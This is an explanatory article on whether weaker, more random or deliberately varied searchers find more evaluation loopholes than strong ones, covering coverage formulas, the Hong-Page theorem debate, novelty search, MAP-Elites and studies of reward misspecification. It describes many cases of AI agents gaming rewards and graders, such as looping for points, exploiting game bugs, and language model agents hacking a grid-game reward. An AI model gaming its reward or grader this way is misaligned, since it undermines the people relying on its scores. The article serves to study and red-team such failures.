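# Diversity versus competence in automated searches for evaluation loopholes and exploits

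## What is compared and how distinct finds are counted

Automated search for evaluation loopholes uses programs, today mostly language models, to find ways a test or an AI system can go wrong. Some searches look for ways to score well on a test without doing the task behind it. Others look for inputs that make a model fail, for instance by giving answers its developer trained it to withhold. Both are forms of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures before others do.

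Anyone running an automated search for loopholes and exploits must decide how to spend a limited budget. The most capable model available is the obvious choice, but it may keep returning to the same few tricks. Researchers in fields as different as evolutionary computation and the economics of teams have argued that weaker, more random or deliberately varied searchers reach solutions that the best ones miss. The evidence is mixed, partly because "diversity" covers several different things and partly because the same searcher can look excellent or poor depending on how one counts its finds.

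### An exploit and the terms for it

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy released a program that learned to play Nintendo games. It used a recording of a person playing to identify numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise, and searched for button presses that made those numbers rise. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the last piece would have ended it and never resumed.

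This is a specification exploit, behaviour that earns the reward or score without doing what the task's designer intended. A searcher is any program or model that looks for exploits or failures, and Murphy's program was one by accident. The grader (called a "verifier" in many papers) is the program or model that decides whether a task was done. In Murphy's case, the numbers in memory acted as the grader. An attacker is source-aware if it can read the grader's code and blind if it can't.

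A failure class is a group of successful attacks that work for the same underlying reason. If the program had paused the game two pieces earlier, or with the blocks stacked differently, that would have been another successful attack but hardly another discovery, because disabling the pause button would stop them all. For a developer who wants to fix a grader, the useful output of a search is the list of classes, since even a thousand attacks from one class call for only one repair.

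### Weaker, more random, or made to vary

A weaker model is one that succeeds less often at the tasks people give it. Its attempts are not necessarily more varied, since it can make the same wrong guess repeatedly. If it helps a search, it does so by missing the route a stronger model takes immediately and happening to find another.

A model's entropy measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is the sum of −q log₂ q over all outputs, where q is each output's probability. A model that picks evenly among eight approaches has an entropy of 3 bits. One that picks a favourite 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time has about 0.56 bits. A user can raise entropy without retraining the model by turning up the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base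 model (a language model after pretraining only) into an assistant or agent. It can lower entropy, sometimes so sharply that researchers speak of entropy collapse. Researchers usually compute entropy over the next fragment of a word, not over whole strategies, so a model can have high entropy while varying only its phrasing.

Variety can also come from outside the model. A search process may keep an archive of earlier finds to guide further search, and compare each new find with the archive using descriptors, the features that decide whether two finds count as different. Quality-diversity search, of which the algorithm MAP-Elites is the standard example, looks for the best solution of each of many kinds instead of one best solution. Such a process works with a strong model or a weak one, and it does not need randomness. For example, a program that works through a fixed checklist of attack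 types enforces variety with an entropy of zero.

Experiments often change two of these properties at once. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version changes both ability and entropy. Comparing a strong model sampled plainly with a weak model that writes to an archive changes ability and process, and probably entropy as well. A win for the weaker model in either comparison is no evidence that weakness helps. Cleaner designs use the same model throughout and change only the temperature or whether the model writes to an archive. Isolating the effect of weakness is harder, because two models of different ability nearly always differ in entropy too.

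### Success rate and coverage

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work or, in some papers, the share of tasks on which an attack works. Coverage is how many of the existing failure classes, or solvable problems, a searcher reaches within a given budget. The two measures can rank searchers in opposite orders.

Number the failure classes, and let pᵢ be the chance that a single try lands in class i. If tries are independent, all n of them miss the class with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so at least one hits it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up over the classes gives the expected number found:

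E(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

For a single problem, the term inside the brackets is known in the language model literature as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds.

With one try, the formula reduces to the sum of the pᵢ, which is the success rate per attempt as long as no try hits two classes at once. As n grows, the term for each class with a pᵢ above zero approaches 1, so E(n) approaches the number of classes the searcher can reach. The success rate therefore determines where the curve starts but not where it levels off.

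Take an invented grader with eleven failure classes and two searchers. Searcher S is strong and concentrated. Each of its tries hits two of the classes with probability 0.30 each, one deep class with probability 0.05, and each of the remaining eight with probability 0.0001. Searcher W is weak and scattered. It hits the same first two classes and the eight rare ones with probability 0.01 each, and it never hits the deep one. Per attempt, S succeeds 65% of the time and W 10%. The expected number of classes found, including the case where the two share the budget equally, is:

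| Tries in total | S alone | W alone | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.35 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 6.34 | 6.11 |
| 1,000 | 3.76 | 10.0 | 10.95 |

Which searcher covers more classes depends on how many tries each gets. W overtakes S at the 34th try, so a study that stopped at 20 would report that the strong searcher covers more, and one that stopped at 50 would report the opposite, even with the same searchers and grader. The result also depends on the price of each try. If a try by W costs a tenth as much as a try by S, the fair comparison is ten tries by S (2.35 classes) with a hundred by W (6.34).

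The value of adding a second searcher depends on how much its finds overlap with the first's. W is valuable because it finds eight classes that S almost never does. If W had hit only the first two classes, giving it half of a thousand tries would have lowered the total from 3.76 to 3.39. An uneven split can also do better than an even one. With a budget of 100 tries, giving ten to S and ninety to W yields an expected 7.14 classes, more than either searcher finds alone, because S needs only a few tries to find the classes it is good at finding.

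A searcher also needs some minimum ability. W has zero chance of finding the deep class on any try, so its chance of missing that class after n tries is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, however large n is. Ability also determines how fast W finds the classes it can reach. If its probabilities were a hundred times smaller, a thousand tries would find 0.95 classes on average instead of 10. A scattered searcher needs small chances in many places, and those chances have to be large enough to produce finds within the available number of tries.

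The formula makes two simplifications that favour neither side but matter when reading real results. It counts every class equally, though the deep class might be the most important, and it assumes that tries are independent, which is false for any searcher that learns from its earlier finds.

### Four ways to measure variety

Counting failure classes takes work, because somebody has to find out why each attack succeeded. Researchers therefore often report cheaper substitutes.

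The easiest measure to compute is word overlap, which counts how many short runs of words the attacks in a set share. Paraphrasing lowers overlap, so a searcher that rewords one trick a hundred times will score as diverse. The measure can also understate variety, because two attacks on a grader's code may differ by a single character and exploit unrelated bugs.

Embedding distance is meant to compare texts by meaning rather than wording. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure is the average distance between these lists, and it mostly reflects subject matter. The same trick applied to a question about cooking and a question about tax law produces two distant embeddings, even though both examples belong to the same failure class.

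Counting filled archive cells comes closer to measuring distinct finds, since the experimenter chooses descriptors that seem relevant, such as attack type and topic. But the count depends on the grid, and dividing each descriptor twice as finely can multiply the number of filled cells without any new discoveries. If a language model assigns finds to cells, its labelling mistakes also fill cells, as do attacks that barely work if the threshold for entry is low. A search process that rewards new cells will also tend to score well on this measure because it was in effect trained for it.

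Confirmed failure classes are the best measure available, but they too depend on a judgement about what counts as "the same reason". One reviewer will count all attacks that tamper with a grader's output as one class, while another will count six. A workable test is to repair the fault behind one attack and see which others stop working. The result depends on how broad the repair is, since redesigning the grader can stop attacks that blocking one string would not. Searchers can still be compared fairly if the same people sort all the finds without knowing which searcher produced them.

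### Estimating what is still unfound

In a real search, nobody knows the pᵢ or how many classes exist, but we can still estimate the chance that the next try will find a new class. The estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of classes found exactly once so far and n is the number of tries. A searcher that has made 200 tries and found nine classes, four of them only once, has an estimated 4/200, or 2%, chance of finding a new class on the next try. Alan Turing devised this method in wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

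The next try finds a new class if it lands in a class i that all n earlier tries missed, so the true chance of a new class is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of classes hit exactly once in n tries is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives the expected value of the Good-Turing estimate, which is the true chance with n − 1 in place of n. The estimate is therefore almost exactly right on average, whatever the pᵢ are. It also estimates the slope of the coverage curve, because the chance of a new class on the next try is E(n + 1) − E(n).

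Marcel Böhme brought the method to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). He treated fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs, as an ecologist's field survey, with each input as a sample and each distinct program behaviour as a species. A tester who has found no bug after a week can then put an upper bound on the remaining risk. If a bug would show up as a new behaviour, the next input is no more likely to reveal a bug than to reveal any new behaviour. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz warned that the classical estimators greatly underestimate the risk for modern fuzzers, which build new inputs out of earlier successes and so become more likely to reach a given bug as the campaign goes on. A language model that reads its own archive violates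 the estimators' assumption of fixed probabilities in the same way.

A more basic limit is that the estimate applies only to the searcher whose tries produced it. In the worked example, S has usually found each of its three classes many times after a hundred tries. In about nine runs out of ten, no class has exactly one hit, so the estimate is zero. That is nearly correct for S, whose next try has a 0.1% chance of finding anything new, but badly wrong for the grader as a whole, because a try by W at that point would have an 8% chance. A flat discovery curve is evidence that one searcher has little left to find, and it often makes sense to change searchers before declaring the grader safe. In this example, switching is already better after eight tries by S, when a ninth has a 6.9% chance of finding a new class and a first try by W has an 8.1% chance.

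### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known argument that diversity can beat ability comes from the study of human teams. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, described a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one best solution. A problem solver is a rule that starts at some solution and stops at another. Its ability is the average value of its stopping points over all starting points. A group works as a relay, each member starting where the last one stopped, until no member can move. They assumed four things:

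- No solver ever ends at a worse solution than it started from, and running a solver again from its own stopping point changes nothing.
- Every solver misses the best solution from at least one starting point ("difficulty").
- At every solution other than the best, at least one solver moves on ("diversity").
- One solver has the highest ability, with no ties.

Hong and Page considered solvers drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. They proved that, with probability one, there are group sizes N₁ and N, with N₁ smaller than N, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperform the N₁ best solvers from a separate draw of N.

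Ten years later, the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the proof in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, arguing that the theorem does little more than restate its hypotheses. She illustrated this with a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group containing all six solvers. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty results almost certainly produces fifty copies of the single best solver. Copies add nothing under the first assumption, so the theorem is comparing the whole pool with one of its members. Thompson also objected that the theorem was false as printed, and that the accompanying computer experiment showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

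The theorem can fail when solutions tie in value. Thompson built a case with four solutions in which b and c have equal value and d is the best. One solver stays put at both b and c, a second moves from b to c, and a third moves from c to b. Some solver can always move, as the diversity assumption requires, but a group that starts at b never reaches d. Daniel Kuehn, in a reply published in 2017, wrote that a simple tie-breaking rule was "entirely sufficient to deal with the mathematical hiccup". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, answered that choosing between b and c is not the difficulty, because no solver in the group can get from either of them to d. Romaniega is right about Thompson's three solvers. A rule that ranked c above b would save the theorem only by disqualifying the third solver, who would then be moving to a lower-ranked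 solution. The theorem does hold under the stronger assumption that at every solution short of the best, some solver can find a strictly better one. Romaniega grants this but objects that it makes the result even more obvious.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports Kuehn's larger claim that Thompson's other criticisms do little to undermine the way political theorists use the result. They do more to undermine its use for automated search, where the problem is the assumption about copies. Thompson remarked that ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times. That is true of a deterministic program, but ten samples from a language model differ, so a hundred tries by the strong searcher S reach more than one try does. By assumption, the theorem's "best" group lacks this advantage.

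Romaniega also proved a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. Its diverse group contains one member who makes one solution worse, which can trap the group in a loop, while its able group always has someone who can move on from any solution short of the best. But Hong and Page called that last property diversity, so the rival theorem is no better a test of ability against diversity. The trap also has no close counterpart in exploit search, where finds accumulate and a useless attempt wastes only the resources spent on it. When answers are pooled by vote, however, bad votes can outweigh good ones. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, worked out how much less correlated a group's votes must be to make up for a given loss of competence.

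### Why the random team won

The computer experiment is the more persuasive half of Hong and Page's paper. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver was an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. It tried its steps in turn, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. Teams of ten random solvers reached an average of 94.53, and teams of the ten individually best solvers reached 92.56. With teams of twenty, the random solvers averaged 94.72 and the best solvers 93.78. The gap shrank because the larger team of best solvers was more varied. In one representative run, the best single solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so the experiment tests diversity against a very small difference in ability.

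Thompson reproduced the result and then tested the explanation. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing two solvers' lists position by position. She argued that if this kind of diversity caused the success, the most diverse teams possible should do better than random teams, but they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), by Daniel Singer, and his joint work with Grim and colleagues defend the diversity reading. Their answer to Thompson depends on how diversity is measured. Thompson had shown that comparing lists position by position is a bad measure. By that measure, the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are as different as two lists can be, but they contain the same three steps, so a team made of such pairs tries very few distinct moves. A better measure is coverage, the number of different step sizes a team includes. Grim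 and colleagues used a fixed rule, with no randomness, to build teams with as many different step sizes as possible, and those teams clearly beat the random ones.

This reply rebuts the randomness explanation, but it makes the original result less surprising. Each solver has three of the twelve steps, so by the coverage formula, the chance that all ten members of a random team lack a given step is 0.75¹⁰, about 6%, and the team has 11.3 of the 12 steps on average. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that the random team had every possible step in nearly half of cases. Such a team tries every step, so skill in choosing which to try can add little.

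Grim and colleagues point out that on a purely random landscape, the best solvers are the luckiest, and a solver's success on one landscape doesn't predict how it will do on the next. They then made neighbouring points resemble each other, so that some steps were good in general. Once the landscape was smooth enough for ability to carry over from one problem to another, the team of best solvers narrowly beat the random team. Allowing more step sizes reversed the result again. At one level of smoothness, the best team won with 12 possible steps, but the random team won with 24.

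Reijula and Kuorikoski structured the landscape another way, by adding a staircase of rising values that only certain combinations of steps could climb. The able teams generally beat the random ones, most clearly when teams were small and the staircase required few different steps. Random teams did slightly better when teams were large and the staircase required many different steps.

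## Novelty search and MAP-Elites in games and simulators

The solvers in Hong and Page's experiment stopped when none of their steps led to a higher value. Many search programs have the same limitation. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, makes randomly altered copies of its current solutions (mutations), scores them, and breeds the next batch from the high scorers. This can fail if the objective is deceptive, meaning that steps that raise the score lead away from the goal.

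*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a person's fingers. Pulling the fingers straight out doesn't work, and the person has to push them together, which at first seems to make things worse. A program that scored each move by how far the fingers had come out would discard the push, and a program that was better at raising this score would get stuck sooner. Understanding how the trap works would help, but a simple evolutionary algorithm has little information about its candidates beyond their scores.

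### Novelty search in a maze

Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's remedy, ignores the objective and rewards each candidate for behaving unlike earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), for i from 1 to k

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour among those in the current population and an archive of past finds, and dist is the experimenter's chosen measure of difference. Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots ended their runs 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that ends at 3.5 metres has a novelty of (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, and one that ends at 9 metres has a novelty of 6.5. The search permanently archives candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold, so later candidates that behave similarly get low novelty scores.

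Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. An evolutionary algorithm bred the neural networks that steered the robots. In one version it rewarded robots for ending near the goal, in another for ending far from where other robots had ended, and in a third it handed out scores at random. All other settings were the same. These are the numbers of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal:

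| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

(A later passage of the paper gives four successes instead of three for the objective-driven search in the hard maze.) Both methods always succeeded in the medium maze, but novelty search also needed fewer robot trials there, about 18,000 on average compared with about 56,000 for the objective-driven search.

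This is a cleaner test of variety than most, since the same algorithm did the searching throughout. The random scores rule out the possibility that any loosening of the pressure to score well would have been enough. The variety that helped was in where the robots went. The objective-driven version also had some variety in network structure, because the algorithm shielded unusual networks from competition, but differently wired networks can drive robots into the same dead end, much as two differently worded attacks can exploit the same bug.

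The last row of the table shows a limit of novelty search. With two walls gone, a robot could leave the maze and score as novel by stopping at a new spot in the empty space outside, without learning anything about corridors. The difference between five successes and two is not statistically significant. Novelty is a useful guide when the environment allows a limited number of behaviours and the search runs out of easy ones.

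*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a similar problem with an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red. Whidden rewarded the agent for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. It left the starting room but then stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. The agent had exploited the way the novelty reward itself was specified, and Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

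The choice of how to measure difference therefore matters a great deal. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats all places at the same distance from the goal as the same, so a useful place on the far side of the maze may not count as new if the search has already found a dead end at that distance. When they instead rounded positions to a coarse four-by-four grid, the search took about three times as long but still solved the maze, because distant places still counted as different. Recording each robot's position 200 times during its run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference.

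Novelty search also did better than objective-driven search at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, with average distances of 4.04 and 2.88 metres respectively. Lehman and Stanley still caution against concluding that novelty search is "better" overall. It does not tend to refine a solution after finding it, so they suggest using an ordinary optimizer to refine its most promising solutions.

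### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, kept the score but limited who competes with whom. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The user chooses a score and one or more descriptors, and divides each descriptor's range into intervals. This makes a grid of cells.
2. The program generates some random solutions, measures the score and descriptors of each, and puts it in the matching cell. If several belong in one cell, the best stays.
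3. The program picks a filled cell at random and makes a mutated copy of its occupant.
4. It measures the copy's score and descriptors. The descriptors determine the copy's cell, which may be far from its parent's.
5. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

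A small invented game shows why this can get around a deceptive score. The field has nine squares, two of them walls, and the number in each square is the score for ending the game there. A bug in the top right corner gives 900 points.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 10 | 900 |
| Centre | 10 | wall | wall |
| Bottom | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The search starts with a solution that ends in the bottom left square. Each mutation moves the endpoint one square along the open path, in either direction with equal probability (at the bottom right, half of the mutations hit the wall and change nothing). A search that keeps only its best solution goes from a score of 20 to 40 to 60 and never leaves, because the path to the bug starts with a drop from 20 to 10.

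MAP-Elites, with row and column as descriptors, keeps the solution worth 10 because its cell was empty. Mutating that solution leads to the one worth 5, the worst on the board, which MAP-Elites also keeps. The bug is two squares from there, and the search finds it after about 31 mutations on average. A search that accepted every mutation regardless of score would take 36, so the archive helps very little on a board this small.

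Suppose the user leaves out the row, so that the archive has only three cells: left, middle and right. The solution worth 10 then falls in the same cell as the one worth 20 and is discarded. The archive fills with 20, 40 and 60, and the program never finds the bug, though a count of filled cells would show complete coverage. If the user leaves out the column instead, the search eventually reaches the bug if the first mutation goes up, because the solution worth 10 gets its own cell. But if the first mutation goes right, the 40 replaces the 20, which was the only solution from which the search could go up. Half of all runs fail this way. A user searching for unknown exploits has to choose descriptors before knowing which differences matter.

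Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, a conventional evolutionary algorithm and a variant of novelty search. The task was to evolve neural networks that could tell whether a target pattern appeared on both sides of an eight-pixel image. The descriptors were how much wiring a network used and how modular it was. Each method had 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled the most cells, followed by random sampling, which filled more than the conventional algorithm, which kept returning to variations on its best networks.

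The search without a goal covered more cells than the search with one, and MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive, covered more than either. Counting filled cells favours MAP-Elites because it is designed to fill them. But it also found the best single network, a result that is harder to dismiss because the conventional algorithm was searching only for that. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some of the successful networks and found that their lineages often passed through many regions of the grid. They described their data as preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

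Keeping so many lines of search going takes many evaluations. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) noted this problem with MAP-Elites in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* and proposed a version that needs fewer. The number of evaluations matters little when each is a quick simulation, but more when each is a long run by an expensive model.

### The Qbert bug

Simple search algorithms sometimes find striking exploits without any reward for novelty. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy from the 1970s. The strategy makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to each, lets each play a game, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. They compared it with a more elaborate evolution strategy from OpenAI, running each algorithm three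 times per game on 400 processors for ten hours per run.

In Qbert the player hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. One of the evolved networks completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. Another network exploited the game's rules without relying on a bug. When an enemy was close behind, it jumped off the edge and the enemy followed. The points for the kill were enough to earn back the lost life, so the network could repeat this indefinitely.

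Judging by the scores, one of the three runs found the blinking-platform bug. Over 30 replays each, the runs' final networks averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. Nearly all of the highest average comes from eight scores of just under a million, and in the other 22 replays that network failed to trigger the bug. The three runs of OpenAI's algorithm averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300, so they evidently did not find it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues called the high scores unprecedented, which suggests that earlier reinforcement learning on this much-used benchmark had not found it either.

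The older algorithm succeeded in one of three runs and the other in none of three, which is very weak evidence that the older one is better at finding bugs. If the two were equally good and exactly one of the six runs succeeded, that run would be the older algorithm's half the time.

The old algorithm is simpler than OpenAI's but not a weaker searcher. In 24 paired comparisons across the eight games, it did significantly better in nine and significantly worse in seven. Each run used thousands of processor-hours and optimized only the score. In another game, Seaquest, most runs of both algorithms got stuck on an easy strategy, diving to the bottom and shooting until the oxygen ran out.

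The case is better evidence for repeating a search. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that runs with identical settings often ended with very different scores. If each run had a one-in-three chance of finding the bug, ten runs would find it 98% of the time. But three runs are too few to estimate that chance precisely, and anything from about 1% to 90% would be compatible with the result.

### Looking for a football program's blunders

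The Qbert exploit turned up during an attempt to play well. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) instead used MAP-Elites to search deliberately for failures in TiZero, a policy (a trained program that chooses actions) for simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier methods by a large margin.

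The search looked for starting positions from which TiZero plays badly. Each candidate specified where the ball and 20 players stood, and a mutation nudged them all at random. One part of the grid divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. The other part listed 51 reference policies, namely 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that came with the game. The score was an estimate of TiZero's regret, meaning how much better another policy would have done in its place:

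regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V(A, B) is 1 if A scores against B, −1 if B scores, and 0 if neither scores within a short period of play. The regret is 1 if a reference policy scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero cannot score against itself. The search averaged four repetitions because the simulator is partly random.

In about 90% of the positions the search found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. Some of these wins are probably luck, since the search kept whichever positions looked worst for TiZero over only four repetitions. But Samvelyan and colleagues describe obvious mistakes. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, shot from narrow angles, failed to tackle slow-moving opponents, and held on to the ball when a teammate was better placed.

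Two control experiments help explain the success. When the program drew positions at random and kept no archive, TiZero did slightly better on average than the reference policies. When the program kept the archive but drew each new position at random instead of mutating an archived one, it nearly matched the full method at first and then fell behind. The archive therefore helped most by supplying positions to mutate.

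Later, stronger versions of TiZero exposed larger regrets than early ones, so these results don't show that weak players are better at exposing mistakes. The three simple bots were still useful because they all reliably passed to well-placed teammates, which exposed TiZero's reluctance to do so. Earlier versions of TiZero may well have shared this reluctance, since they came from the same training.

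A program can also play a game badly and still be good at finding exploits in it. Samvelyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained programs that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games, although amateurs could easily beat those programs. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which required a lot of computation.

The full grid has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells, but this is a poor measure of the number of failure classes. The same kind of own goal fills two cells if it starts from two parts of the pitch. If an offside pass and an own goal begin with the ball in the same place, against the same reference policy, they fall in the same cell and the search keeps only the one with the higher regret. The position of the ball shows where TiZero fails, but Samvelyan and colleagues had to watch the games to learn why. Samvelyan and others later used MAP-Elites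 to search for attacks on language models.

### What anecdotes about loopholes can show

Ordinary reward-driven learning, with no archive and no bonus for novelty, also finds many loopholes. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes of AI systems surprising their developers. In one, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it with the game's own score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without ever finishing the race.

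Another group trained agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units had shields that recovered over time, so the agents let the shields recover and attacked again instead of killing the units. In experiments without this intermediate reward, the agents left the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently.

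In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, competition between two teams produced a series of tricks. Hiders pushed ramps out of the arena through its walls, and seekers rode on boxes to get into shelters. Each team's progress changed the problem facing the other, which may have created some of the variety that MAP-Elites gets from its archive.

One anecdote suggests that more capable searchers find more loopholes. In the dungeon game NetHack, Martin Klissarov and colleagues had agents try to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. They added a reward based on a language model's judgment of what counts as progress in the game. The agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate, but did so without leaving the first level. They ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random, and waited until one next to them looked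 like the Oracle. This counted as success because the grader checked only appearances. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, and the researchers speculated that the language model's guidance had made the search more powerful. They may be right, but the guidance also changed what the agents were rewarded for, so greater ability is not the only possible explanation.

Counting the anecdotes that involve each kind of searcher would reveal little about which kind is more likely to find loopholes. The collection came from a call for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so it omits uneventful runs. The counts would also depend on how many projects use each method. Suppose 10,000 projects use reward-driven learning and 1% of them find a loophole, while 100 projects use quality-diversity search and 10% do. A complete record would contain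 100 stories about reward-driven learning and ten about quality-diversity search, although a quality-diversity project was ten times as likely to produce one. The tasks and budgets also differ from story to story, and people must notice a loophole before they can report it. They are more likely to notice a score of a million than a small unearned advantage.

The anecdotes are better evidence that different methods can find the same exploit. Sumeet Batra and colleagues used a quality-diversity method to find as many ways of walking as possible, and removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot falls. The simulated humanoid dropped to the ground and slid on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor. MAP-Elites had earlier produced a six-legged robot that flipped over and moved without using its feet. In two other cases, evolution and later reinforcement learning exploited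 rewards for movement by producing tall bodies that fell over.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is not specific to one type of optimizer. If different kinds of searcher often find the same failures, adding a second kind will uncover fewer new failures than its success rate suggests. Measuring this overlap requires running both searchers on the same task with the same budget and recording unsuccessful searches as well as successful ones. A fair test of ability between agents of different strength facing the same faulty reward requires the same procedure.

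## Weaker and stronger agents given faulty rewards

An agent can exploit a faulty reward without looking for faults, because its training or instructions push it towards a high score. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning to test whether stronger agents do this more often. The four simulated environments were road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for these environments and paired each with a "true" reward that scored what the designer wanted.

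### A car that never merges

In one traffic task, a network controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

A hypothetical example shows why this earns a higher reward. Suppose twenty cars are driving along a 3-kilometre stretch and the network controls one more, which is on the ramp. If that car merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second and the average trip takes 120 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other twenty travel at 30 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 28.6 even though the stationary car counts as zero. But if that car is still waiting when the simulation ends after an hour, the average trip takes at least 267 seconds.

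Above a certain network size, the proxy reward suddenly rose and the true reward suddenly fell, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They saw this with four of the nine proxies. With a fifth, for insulin dosing, the true reward fell without a sudden shift, and with the other four it did not fall as networks grew. One of these four, a Riverraid proxy, rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also earned more of the game's own points.

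A researcher who tried only small networks on the merging task could have concluded that its reward was sound. Leaving a car on a ramp is an easy manoeuvre, so the small networks presumably could not discover that doing so increases the reward.

Pan and colleagues measured ability mainly by network size, which they varied by factors of 100 to 10,000. They also checked three other measures. In Riverraid, with a reward that put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, they let the network choose its acceleration more finely, and in the COVID simulation, they gave the network better information by testing more of the population. Both changes lowered the true reward, the second only slightly, but neither clearly raised the proxy reward. These two checks therefore give little support to the idea that more able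 agents are better at exploiting a proxy.

### One exploit at four model sizes

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar comparison with language models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In one grid game, Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track but earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Before reinforcement learning, none of the models scored well or showed a gap between points and progress. After it, models of all four sizes stepped back and forth over a single arrow. Even the smallest model could evidently find this exploit, so no size threshold appeared.

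The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored about 22 points from the loop, less than the roughly 24 that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored by completing laps without any training on the game. Çağatan and Zhao explain the loop as a failure of exploration. Their training method samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that do better than the rest. The models were competent enough to go straight for the nearest points, so no attempt completed a lap and there was no better behavior to reinforce.

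Rewarding higher entropy did not fix this. A small bonus made no difference in Boat Race, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent. The bonus made the models vary their words, but to find the lap they had to stick with a different route for many moves. In another game, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the same unsafe shortcut. The models in these experiments failed to find the intended behaviour, but a search for exploits can get stuck in the same way and miss a second exploit.

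### Why weaker coding agents have larger gaps

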